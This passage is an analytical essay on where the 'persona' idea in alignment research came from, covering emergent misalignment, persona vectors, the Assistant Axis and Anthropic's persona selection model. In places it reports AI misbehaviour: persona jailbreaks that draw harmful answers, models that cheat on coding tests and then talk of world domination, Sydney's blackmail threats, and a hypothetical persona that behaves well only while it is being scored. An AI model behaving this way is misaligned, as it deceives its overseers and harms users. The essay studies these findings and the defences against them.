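Wang and colleagues do not cite janus, Andreas or Murray Shanahan in their paper. In the appendix where they call the toxic persona a "simulated character", they cite work on jailbreaks and on interpreting features, but nothing on simulators.

The reference list includes six posts from LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, so a dislike of citing web forums can't explain the missing citation. One of the posts is by nostalgebraist, whose 2020 method for seeing which words a direction makes more likely helped the researchers interpret the toxic persona feature. At least some of the team evidently read the site where janus published, and they cited posts from it when they used them.

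In a passage headed "Modeling personas", they instead name *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) as the closest earlier work. These academic researchers wanted to explain how a model can tell truth from falsehood when its training text mixes the two without labels. They suggested that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, so a model can group them into a truthful persona and use it on subjects where it has no other guide to what is true.

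To test this, they fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. They then asked it about unrelated misconceptions, which the training answers didn't cover. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training it on false answers instead reduced the rate to 10%. Training it on ordinary trivia questions didn't make it more truthful, so practice at answering questions wasn't the cause.

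Joshi and colleagues also trained models on arithmetic equations written by invented "agents", some of which used the correct meaning of each symbol and others a wrong one. When the same agents were reliable across many symbols, a model could extend an agent's honesty or dishonesty to a symbol it had never seen that agent use. The researchers found no such clear pattern when each agent was reliable on a different handful of symbols. This is much closer to a controlled test of the persona idea than anything in OpenAI's paper, because the researchers could decide whether the training data contained personas.

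Joshi and colleagues took their notion of an agent from Andreas and thanked him for his input, and they didn't cite janus either. The citations behind OpenAI's persona interpretation therefore lead through their paper to Andreas, who most likely reached his thesis independently of "Simulators".

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work, including OpenAI's own 2017 study of Amazon reviews, as evidence that a single direction can control a general property of a model's output. They credit Anthropic's researchers with inspiring their method of comparing a model before and after training.

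The acknowledgements list Hubinger, who gave feedback on the paper, and Leo Gao, who gave technical advice. Both had commented on drafts of "Simulators". Jack Lindsey, Sam Marks and Evans also gave feedback. Someone around the project very likely knew janus's argument, but the acknowledgements don't record what anyone suggested. Gao's expertise is an obvious reason to thank him, because he was the first author of the paper on which OpenAI based its autoencoder.

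Most of the work would have gone ahead without the earlier writings. The question came from Betley's result, and the search for features required no hypothesis about characters. But once the researchers suspected that they had found a persona, the idea affected what they did next. For example, they compared persona jailbreaks with other kinds, which would have been odd otherwise. A source for the persona idea would therefore deserve credit for an additional analysis, which falls somewhere in the middle of the scale that Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues used.

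In its summary for general readers, OpenAI goes further than in the paper. It recommends predicting the effects of training by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and then how that person would behave elsewhere. This advice is almost the persona selection model in practical form. Anthropic published its account of that model eight months later, drawing on these results. OpenAI could easily have derived the advice from janus, but it could just as easily have derived it from the toxic persona feature its own team had spent months studying.

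### What Betley and Tan remembered

In 2026 an advocate of janus's theory reported asking Betley and Tan whether it had influenced the original experiment. Both said that they had of course read "Simulators" and had come across ideas derived from it in later years, but that it hadn't guided their work. They had run many experiments, noticed something odd and investigated it. The outcome surprised them and most of the other researchers they informally polled before submitting the paper.

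If this is accurate, it's a clear case of shared background. Readers of their paper could not have detected it, because the paper doesn't cite janus.

The testimony is second-hand, from an advocate who paraphrased both researchers together. One might expect an advocate to exaggerate janus's influence, which makes a report of no influence more believable. But this advocate also argued that evidence for a theory is more convincing when the people who found it weren't looking for it, and so had a reason to welcome that report. Neither Evans nor OpenAI's authors took part in these conversations. How OpenAI's team came to think in terms of personas is still unknown.

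### Did simulator theory predict the result?

The same advocate made the bolder claim that emergent misalignment was obvious in advance to anyone who applied janus's theory properly. The argument is similar to the example with three characters. A model trained on many unexplained security holes has to infer what sort of person would write them. One possibility is an internet troll, who would be unpleasant on any subject.

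The advocate's evidence that someone predicted this comes from the advocate's own earlier posts. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (Dearnaley, 2023) discussed the danger of deceitful AI. A related essay from about the same time warned that a base model has learned every kind of human manipulation from its training text, and that reinforcement learning will make the model use a trick more often if it happens to earn a higher score from human raters.

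The quoted passage was a good prediction of how rewarding flattery could produce more flattery, and it correctly locates the source of bad behaviour in pre-training. But it doesn't predict the surprising result, that one narrow fault can lead to many unrelated ones. The advocate made that connection in 2026, by remarking that nobody is a psychopath in only one area of life.

The list of possible characters is also too flexible to be a prediction. Besides the troll, to which the advocate gave a probability of no more than about 20%, the advocate considered a spy maintaining a cover and an assistant preparing examples for a security course. Either would write the insecure code and then give harmless answers about an imaginary dinner party. If Betley's model had remained pleasant on every other subject, a supporter could have said that it was playing the spy.

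The advocate also put the odds against OpenAI's "bad boy" trace arising by random chance at a thousand to one or more. The persona explanation should be compared with another explanation rather than with chance. For instance, models may learn which kinds of bad behaviour tend to occur together in text, without representing anyone who behaves that way. That might well explain hostile answers after training on bad code, but it is a weaker explanation of why o3-mini named a character. The trace therefore does favour personas, but by much less than a thousand to one.

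In the same account, the advocate concedes that results look obvious in hindsight and that nobody guided by the theory found this one first. The theory's supporters could have run the experiment at least a year earlier.

Joshi and colleagues came closer to anticipating emergent misalignment. Sixteen months before Betley's paper, they used a hypothesis about personas, built on Andreas's work, to design an experiment, and found that training a model on false answers made it less truthful about unrelated subjects. They tested only for the fault they had trained, so they didn't discover that a model trained to have one fault might acquire others.

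## Anthropic's persona vectors and Assistant Axis, August 2025 to January 2026

OpenAI's researchers had searched through 2.1 million features before they concluded that one of them was a persona. That summer, a team working with Anthropic published a method that starts with a chosen trait. A user names the trait, such as "evil", and describes it in a sentence or two, and the software finds a matching direction in the model's activity.

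Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey called such a direction a persona vector. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, according to *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's post introducing their paper. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Five months later, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

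### From a word to a direction

*Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads a description of the trait and writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions that could reveal the trait, such as one about how to treat animals. The model under study then answers each question ten times under each instruction. It may write that animals should suffer and die when given the evil instruction, and that people should treat them with kindness when given the helpful one.

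At a given layer of the network, the persona vector is

*v* = *ā*(*Y*⁺) − *ā*(*Y*⁻),

where *Y*⁺ is the set of replies that show the trait, *Y*⁻ is the set that don't, and *ā* is the model's average activity over the words of those replies. Both sets consist of English sentences about the same subjects. Whatever they have in common contributes equally to both averages, so the subtraction removes it.

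The remainder should be the trait, but it could include any other difference between the two sets. Evil replies might also be angrier or shorter. To check, the researchers steered the models by adding each vector to their activity. With the evil vector the models talked about unethical acts, with the sycophancy vector they flattered the user, and with the hallucination vector they made things up. This confirms that each vector affects its trait, but the vector could still include other differences.

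Chen's team also broke the evil vector down with a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues report that its components included features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pre-training texts about those subjects. Like OpenAI's toxic persona feature, the vector therefore seems to consist largely of concepts the model had learned before it was trained as an assistant.

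### Monitoring, prevention and screening

The simplest use of persona vectors is monitoring. The researchers wrote instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then measured how far the model's activity at the end of the prompt lay along the trait's persona vector. The further it lay, the more strongly the reply showed the trait, as scored by GPT-4.1-mini. Since the measurement comes before the model starts writing, a developer could in principle use it to prevent a bad reply.

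Inspired by emergent misalignment, the team then turned to training. They built datasets meant to give a model bad traits, including one of wrong answers to maths problems. Models trained on those answers showed all three main bad traits. Across the datasets, the change in a model's behaviour correlated strongly with its shift along the relevant vector.

The same vectors move whether a prompt or training changes the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues later suggested on this basis that training can work like conditioning, much as Evan Hubinger and colleagues had proposed for RLHF in 2023. The result is consistent with that idea but only weakly supports it, because a direction that measures evil should show an increase whatever made the model more evil.

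The researchers could remove a trait after training by subtracting its vector, but this made the model worse at MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They had more success with what they called preventative steering, in which they added the evil vector while training the model on the bad examples and stopped adding it afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to predict when the model's activity is 4 units further along the evil vector than usual. Ordinary training would adjust the model's parameters until they produced that shift. If the researchers add the 4 units themselves throughout training, the parameters don't need to change to produce it. When the researchers stop adding them, the model returns to roughly where it began. Anthropic loosely compares this to a vaccine and reports that it limited the bad traits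 with little or no loss on MMLU.

Persona vectors can also flag bad data before any training takes place. For each dataset, the researchers calculated what they called the projection difference,

(*ā*(dataset replies) − *ā*(model's own replies)) · *v*/|*v*|,

where the model's own replies are its answers to the same prompts. The subtraction matters because a dataset full of polite replies won't change a model that is already just as polite. Across eight fine-tuning datasets, a higher score on a trait went with a larger increase in that trait after training.

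"Persona Vectors" applied the same calculation to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large dataset of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the conversations that scored highest for a trait showed more of it than models trained on a random sample, and models trained on the lowest-scoring ones generally showed less. The pattern held after another language model filtered out conversations that obviously showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring conversations looked harmless. For example, romantic and sexual role-play scored highly for sycophancy, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

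### Product failures and older steering methods

Anthropic cites failures of commercial chatbots as motivation for the work. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. xAI's Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a short time. In its report on the paper, VentureBeat adds a third case, a change to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 that made it flatter users and endorse harmful behaviour. Anthropic admits that its own attempts to shape a model's character are "more of an art than a science", and says that it wants more precise control.

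The method clearly comes from earlier research on steering. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which reuses the procedure, traces the subtraction of averages to three earlier papers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes persona vectors as an extension of contrastive activation addition, the technique in one of those papers. Alex Turner and others had already shown that a direction computed from a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" could control the sentiment and topic of a model's text. Nina Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with many contrasting examples. As Lu and colleagues note, Panickssery's team used the resulting direction to control sycophancy and hallucination, two of the three traits that Chen's team concentrated on.

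Hubinger and Turner, who co-wrote Panickssery's paper, both knew janus's argument, and Turner criticized it. Anyone who believes that models represent concepts as directions can subtract one average activation from another, so the technique doesn't depend on the idea of characters.

The project's connections with earlier persona research are more recent. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports outside researchers, led the work. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety organisations Constellation and Truthful AI. Evans had co-written the paper on emergent misalignment six months earlier, which helps explain why the team built its training experiments around that result.

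The researchers also posted a summary on LessWrong, the forum where janus had published. The summary, also called *Persona vectors*, opens by stating that language models interact with users through a "simulated 'Assistant' persona". Anthropic's June 2024 description of Claude's character training did not distinguish between a model and a character the model plays. Neither the LessWrong summary nor Anthropic's post mentions janus, Jacob Andreas, Murray Shanahan or nostalgebraist. This omission means little, because neither post names any other researchers, not even those whose steering method the team had extended.

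The summary comes closest to using the idea of a simulated character when it discusses an unsolved puzzle. The team computed the vectors from replies that already showed a trait, yet adding a vector could bring the trait about, and the vectors also predicted the effects of fine-tuning. They suspected that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many words, so a model expressing one now will probably still express it shortly afterwards. This resembles Andreas's thesis that a model represents the traits of a text's author and uses them to continue the text. But the team offered their idea as a possible explanation of results they already had.

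The name "persona vectors" is imprecise, because evil and sycophancy are traits that many different characters could share. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that nobody has defined "persona" precisely for language models and that recent papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Chen's team could have called their directions trait vectors without changing their results. Steering research and the failures of commercial chatbots are enough to explain the method, and emergent misalignment explains most of the training experiments. If janus had any influence on the persona vectors paper, it was probably on the wording.

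### A map of 275 characters

The LessWrong summary ended with the question of whether the same methods could describe "the space of all personas", and how many dimensions that space would have. Lu and colleagues took up that question. Lindsey was the only author the two papers shared.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from editors and gamers to ghosts, oracles and hives. Claude wrote five instructions for each role, and the researchers combined each instruction with 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. That gave 1,200 replies per role. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model was fully playing the role, playing it while still calling itself an AI, or not playing it at all. The researchers averaged the model's activity separately for the first two kinds of reply, so one role could produce two vectors.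 This gave between 377 and 463 vectors for each of the three models tested, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the points. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A few of these directions accounted for most of the differences between roles.

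| Model | Directions that cover 70% of the variation | Roles at one end of the main direction | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The main direction was much the same in all three models. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. The later directions were less similar across models and harder to interpret.

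The researchers then had each model answer the same questions as the default Assistant and looked at where the resulting point fell. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the main direction. On the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The characters therefore seemed to differ most in how much they resembled the Assistant.

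This result depends partly on the list. Principal component analysis finds the biggest differences in whatever data it receives, and a list with plenty of consultants and plenty of ghosts will produce a direction that runs from consultants to ghosts. It didn't have to put the Assistant at the very end of that direction, though. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles and found a similar main direction, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. (Claude had helped to write that list too.)

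For the rest of the paper they used a simpler direction, which they called the Assistant Axis:

(average activity as the default Assistant) − (average activity over all fully played roles).

Two findings are evidence that the direction between the two averages matters. It was close to the main direction from the analysis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 a right angle), and moving a model along it changed the identity stated in the model's responses. The direction's existence alone is not evidence, because any two averages have a difference.

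When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Steered further, it gave its name as C-17 and prayed to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also turned mystical and theatrical under strong steering. Under weaker steering, Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones.

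Steering in the other direction, towards the Assistant, considerably reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. The researchers tested 1,100 of these from an existing dataset. Without steering, the jailbreaks got harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without the persona got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. With steering, the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended a boycott instead of sabotage.

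### The axis in base models

A reader of "Simulators" had earlier suggested that post-training selects a character the model already has. Whether the axis exists before post-training bears on that suggestion. Anthropic's post on the paper says the axes of base models and their post-trained versions looked very similar, but the experiments behind this claim are more modest than the post makes them sound.

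In one experiment, the researchers gave the base version of Gemma the replies that the post-trained version had written, recorded its activity, and repeated the analysis. The three main directions matched those of the post-trained model with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This shows that the base model distinguishes characters such as bards and consultants in much the same way as the post-trained model. But base Gemma was only reading the characters' replies, so the experiment doesn't show that it would play them in the same way.

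The other experiment is more convincing. The researchers extracted the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. They had the steered models complete phrases that don't mention an assistant, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions describing supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer describing a religious or spiritual purpose. More completions also described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful.

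Lu and colleagues concluded that the axis mainly derives from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. This supports the selection idea, but the test has a limitation similar to the one in OpenAI's study. A base model's output can only reflect the parts of the axis that already have meaning in that model, so the test would miss any trait that post-training created from nothing.

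### Drift

The researchers used the axis to track a model's position through a conversation. They had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each conversation. The models under study stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

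The model's "drift" appears to be more an immediate response to the user's latest message than a gradual loss of character. The content of that message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A request for a checklist brought the model back towards the Assistant, and a demand to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out moved it away. Long conversations still matter, because later messages depend on what came before.

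In one example, a jailbreak had Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the Assistant, but requests for ordinary explanations gradually returned it to its normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

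To test whether distance from the Assistant is dangerous, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. Replies close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

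That makes persona vectors harder to use as a warning system. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors again while models were playing different characters, and found that a trait such as assertiveness is represented differently in each. A vector taken from the default Assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from it, which is when a developer would need it most.

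#### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues limited drift with what they called activation capping. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the chosen limit, they replaced *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0).

If the limit is 5 and the activity along the axis is 7, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the activity is only 2, the formula adds 3 to bring it up to 5. Despite the name, this sets a minimum level of activity along the Assistant Axis.

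The researchers set the limit at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded while mapping the characters, which is about the Assistant's usual value. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's post gives roughly 50%), while performance held up on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and limits they tried, so the figure may somewhat overstate the method's effect.

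The researchers also replayed some worrying conversations with capping switched on. Qwen had originally encouraged a user who believed they were awakening its consciousness, even after the user mentioned that relatives were concerned. With capping, it hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's hints about suicide. With capping, it recognised the signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. All the users were simulated, and none of the three models tested was a leading commercial system or had reasoning switched on.

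### What the Assistant Axis owed to the idea of a character

Unlike Chen's team, Lu and colleagues began from a theory. They write in their introduction that a base model can play different characters by predicting what each might say, and that post-training teaches it to play a particular one, the Assistant. They then ask whether that character corresponds to a direction or region in the model's activity, and how reliably the model stays in character. To answer these questions, they collected replies from 275 characters and looked for the Assistant among them, which made sense only because they already supposed the Assistant might be one of them.

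"The Assistant Axis" cites Shanahan's paper in *Nature* for the claim that a model can play different characters, and again in its review of earlier research for the argument that role-play and simulation are useful ways to understand language models. It cites Anthropic's 2021 paper with the fourteen conversations for the helpful, honest and harmless Assistant, and it cites Chen's team and the earlier work on steering for its method. Its 37 references include nothing by janus, Andreas or nostalgebraist.

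Lu and colleagues relied mostly on the simpler idea in Shanahan's paper, that a chatbot plays a part. Superposition, which the paper credits to janus, is the part that certainly came from janus, but it had no visible effect on the experiments. Lu and colleagues averaged each role over hundreds of replies and gave each turn of a conversation a single position on the axis, so they couldn't have detected several characters present at once.

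Lindsey, Jack Gallagher and Kyle Fish, three of the five authors, worked at Anthropic. Christina Lu was at the University of Oxford and belonged to both the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Jonathan Michala was also at MATS, which lists Lindsey as a mentor (*Jack Lindsey*). The authors thank Cem Anil for early guidance and Ethan Perez for supporting the programmes. Anil and Perez had co-written Anthropic's 2023 study of influence functions, which cited janus, so the authors could have learned of the earlier discussion from either of them.

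Public chatbot failures again motivated the work. The paper cites a *New York Times* report from June 2025 about chatbots that had fed users' delusions, and Anthropic's post mentions evil alter egos and blackmail in test scenarios. Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, similarly says the team is interested in personas because the Assistant's character sometimes changes over a conversation. Lindsey trained as a computational neuroscientist and joined Anthropic in about 2024, when janus's ideas had been circulating for well over a year.

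In the same interview, Lindsey compares the model to an author who sometimes departs from the character to tell a better story. A test scenario that gives an AI both a threat of replacement and evidence of an executive's affair resembles a play with a gun on the wall in the first act, which an author would be inclined to have fired later. Cleo Nardo reasoned about stories in a similar way in 2023. But Lindsey gave the interview in April 2026, two months after the persona selection model appeared, so it's weak evidence of what the team believed when it designed the experiments. The drift results don't settle the question either, because they would look the same if emotional messages simply called for a different style of reply.

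The idea of the Assistant as one character among many thus shaped the second paper's question and most of its measurements, which puts it close to the top of the scale that Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues used. The main finding didn't quite depend on the idea, because the version with 240 traits produced a similar axis. Someone could have reached that version just by lengthening the list of traits in Chen's paper. But they would have had less reason to measure the distance between characters such as a ghost and a consultant, or to give a base model the start of a sentence about its job and see what kind of character the completion suggested.

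The case for janus as the source is much weaker. Lu and colleagues had two closer sources, Shanahan's paper and the question at the end of the LessWrong summary, and by 2026 they could have encountered the idea almost anywhere in their field. Shared background fits the evidence best, and only testimony from Lu or Lindsey about what they had read before the project would change that conclusion.

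## "The void" and Anthropic's persona selection model, June 2025 to February 2026

In June 2025, nostalgebraist, whose earlier remark about ChatGPT had changed Scott Alexander's mind, published *the void* (2025), an essay of about 17,000 words on where the Assistant came from and what that means for AI safety. OpenAI published its work on persona features the same month.

The essay starts much as "Simulators" does, with the idea that a model that learns to predict text also learns about whatever produced the text. nostalgebraist then applied this idea to chatbots. A model that has to continue a speech by Barack Obama can draw on a huge amount of writing by and about him. But when Anthropic wrote its fourteen conversations in 2021, the helpful AI assistant they portrayed didn't exist, so the training data contained nothing about it. The model had a few adjectives and some sample chats to go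 on, and had to guess the rest of the character, which is the void of the title.

Post-training defines only part of the Assistant's character, since raters can reward politeness in thousands of conversations without settling what the Assistant cares about. According to the essay, the rest comes from text about AI. Later models learned what an AI assistant is like partly from what people had written about the first chatbots, which ended up in their training data. nostalgebraist was especially critical of AI safety researchers, who had published many accounts online of AI systems deceiving people and turning on them, and so might have helped create the character they feared.

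A commenter on "Simulators" had raised this feedback loop in 2022, and Anthropic's influence-function study had found some evidence for it. Nostalgebraist added that the Assistant should be unusually open to such influence because so little else defines it.

Two readers thought the void was less special than it sounds. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Richard Ngo argued that people also start out with vague identities. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later.

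### Hubinger, Marks and janus in one discussion

Evan Hubinger, Sam Marks and janus all commented on "The void" in the summer of 2025. Their comments are a publicly visible case of contact between janus's circle and the labs, most of which has to be pieced together from acknowledgements.

Hubinger agreed with nearly everything in "The void", but doubted that writing about misaligned AI has much effect. He proposed a toy model with only two personas, a good one and a bad one. More discussion of AI risk in the training data might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, whereas post-training shifts it by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the base model considers the good persona 100 times as likely as the bad one. A two-bit shift toward the bad persona would reduce that to 25 times. If post-training then multiplies the odds by a million, they end up at 25 million to one instead of 100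 million to one, which would make no noticeable difference.

This is the persona selection model in miniature, eight months before Anthropic published it, from someone who later commented on the draft.

Vivek Hebbar replied that real training is so far from Bayesian that the argument might only halve the worry. Jan Kulveit suspected that post-training could make something from pre-training permanent, such as a persona that lives under surveillance and is fluent in doublethink. Rewarding good behaviour wouldn't remove that persona, because it would behave well whenever it thought someone was scoring it.

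Marks called the essay's perspective valuable but doubted that better stories about AI would help much, because developers will sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident. For example, a model may pass a coding test by writing the expected answers straight into the program. Rewarding that teaches the model something about its character that no amount of friendly fiction will cancel out. Developers could get better at catching the cheating, or they could persuade the model that it is compatible with being good, perhaps by giving it a "hall pass" during training. Marks described the second approach as a bit crazy.

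janus was less worried about any particular text than about how developers react to it. A safety method that fails when a model reads the wrong thing was going to fail anyway. Earlier chatbots were a different matter, because janus thought they influence later models more than any discussion does. Suppose that new models tend to slip into the role of Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Developers could penalise every mention of Sydney, but the model would still know about it and would have learned to hide what it knows. janus preferred training that lets a model acknowledge Sydney's influence and explain how it differs.

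By the summer of 2025, Marks and Hubinger were both publicly discussing what training implies about a character, on the same web page as janus. Anthropic's theory therefore developed in contact with the earlier writers, though this doesn't show who persuaded whom.

### Jan's objection

On LessWrong, Jan called the essay a great read but thought it underestimated post-training, and mentioned having "talked to Janus about this a bunch back in the day".

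Jan's profile links to an account under the name Jan H. Kirchner, though its biography still describes a doctoral student in neuroscience. Foresight Institute's undated profile, *Jan Kirchner*, describes a former neuroscientist who helped write the GPT-4 technical report and is "currently a researcher at Anthropic". It also lists work on auditing language models for hidden objectives, a project with Marks as first author that was already public at the time of this exchange. Kirchner was therefore very probably at Anthropic by then, although the post was a personal comment.

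Kirchner also knew the theory better than most, having co-written part of the "Simulators seminar sequence", a series of posts that tried to put janus's ideas into mathematical form, and defended and corrected its propositions in the comments. Kirchner contributed to OpenAI's best-known model and later went to Anthropic. Despite having helped develop janus's theory, Kirchner thought it was useful for base models but "really struggles" with what post-training does to them.

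Jan thought that enough reinforcement learning creates new circuits, rather than just turning some of a base model's circuits up and others down. Jan wrote that it is tempting to assume post-training only adjusts existing circuits, because then the theory survives almost unchanged. That assumption may have been reasonable when post-training was short compared with pre-training, but Jan thought it had stopped being true in the past year or two. Jan also appealed to interpretability research. When someone asks a chatbot for the best restaurant in the Mission (a district of San Francisco), the model has a circuit about restaurants and the Mission, and it doesn't seem to represent itself as predicting a helpful AI's answer.

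nostalgebraist asked which results Jan had in mind, and pointed to some on the other side. In the auditing project, researchers had trained a model to exploit certain biases in the system that scored its replies. Features that were active on abstract descriptions of those biases also became active on the markers between the human's and the Assistant's turns, and they influenced the behaviour. The model had apparently filed the biases under facts about the Assistant. nostalgebraist conceded that nobody had similar evidence of a model representing itself as the predictor, but saw no reason to expect any, since it wouldn't help the model predict the next word.

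This deals with the restaurant example fairly well, because a model predicting a knowledgeable Assistant would need a circuit about restaurants too. It doesn't deal with heavy reinforcement learning. Another reader pointed out that interpretability tools weren't good enough to settle that question. New circuits might extend old ones, and a model's early character might affect what it tries during reinforcement learning, and therefore what it learns.

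Jan agreed with nostalgebraist's complaint that safety researchers don't spend enough time with the models and don't listen to the people who do. Jan found it strange that some people in the lab didn't know about the "infinite backrooms", a well-known collection of conversations between chatbots, but also defended them because the enthusiasts rarely publish set-ups that anyone else can reproduce. If Jan was right about these colleagues, familiarity with janus's ideas varied widely within the lab.

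### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues published *The Persona Selection Model* on 23 February 2026. They said they aimed to articulate and name an existing idea, gather the evidence for it and work out what it means for AI development.

According to the theory, pre-training gives a model a whole range of personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. If *h* is a hypothesis about the Assistant, *x* is a request and *y* is the reply in the training data, then

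*P*(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*h*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*).

The rule in the example of the obedient, careless and malicious programmers applies to more than morals. Jan Betley and others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of one in a million to the Assistant being a nineteenth-century speaker. If such a speaker uses the old name nine times in ten and a modern speaker does so once in a thousand, each example multiplies the odds by 900. After three examples, the odds are about 700 to 1 in favour of a nineteenth-century Assistant.

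Training narrows the range of possible Assistants but leaves more than one, so the conversation still affects which one the model plays. In another of Betley's experiments, researchers trained a model to talk like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

The most persuasive evidence of this kind comes from an experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it did so in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing this. The result makes sense if the model had learned a fact about a character and could act on it, but there would be no reason to expect it if post-training only strengthened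 habits.

Marks and colleagues allow that post-training does more than select a persona. No character in the pre-training data knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn this later. In their account, it learns that the Assistant is someone who knows the format. That's reasonable, but it goes beyond Bayes' rule, which can't raise a probability from zero. In their theory, "refines" covers everything that selection can't do, and they don't say how much that is.

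Some of the behavioural evidence is weaker. To see what secret goal Claude Opus 4 might invent, the researchers started its private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding one. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Nothing in Claude's training would reward an interest in paperclips, so the goal must come from those stories. But the researchers had already supplied the premise that there was a secret goal, so the result is better evidence of where the model gets its ideas about AI villains than of how it plays the Assistant without such a prompt.

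### Giving permission to cheat

The theory's best practical application is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompt so that bad behaviour becomes acceptable. Betley's classroom comparison had already shown in February 2025 that training on insecure code mostly did no wider harm if the user had asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues credit the technique to two papers from later that year, one by Wichers and others and one by Tan and others.

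Anthropic had a similar success with the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then talked of world domination. Marks and colleagues report that explicitly asking the model to cheat during training removed the wider misbehaviour. They compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

In the formula, the new prompt changes *x* but not *y*, so the example no longer favours a malicious Assistant over a helpful one.

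Marks's "hall pass" was the same idea, and the reasoning behind it was explicitly about character. But anyone who read Betley's control experiment could have tried the technique without knowing about janus or even thinking about personas. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when the prompt invites it, as it might learn any other conditional rule. The persona account adds a way to guess which prompts will work. Under that account, the prompt has to make the behaviour innocent, so a random phrase at the start should work much less well.

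The same reasoning applies to smaller choices. If an operator wants the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential, developers could train it to say either that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues recommend the second answer because the first is a lie, and training on it is evidence that the Assistant is a liar.

### Would the opposite result have fitted too?

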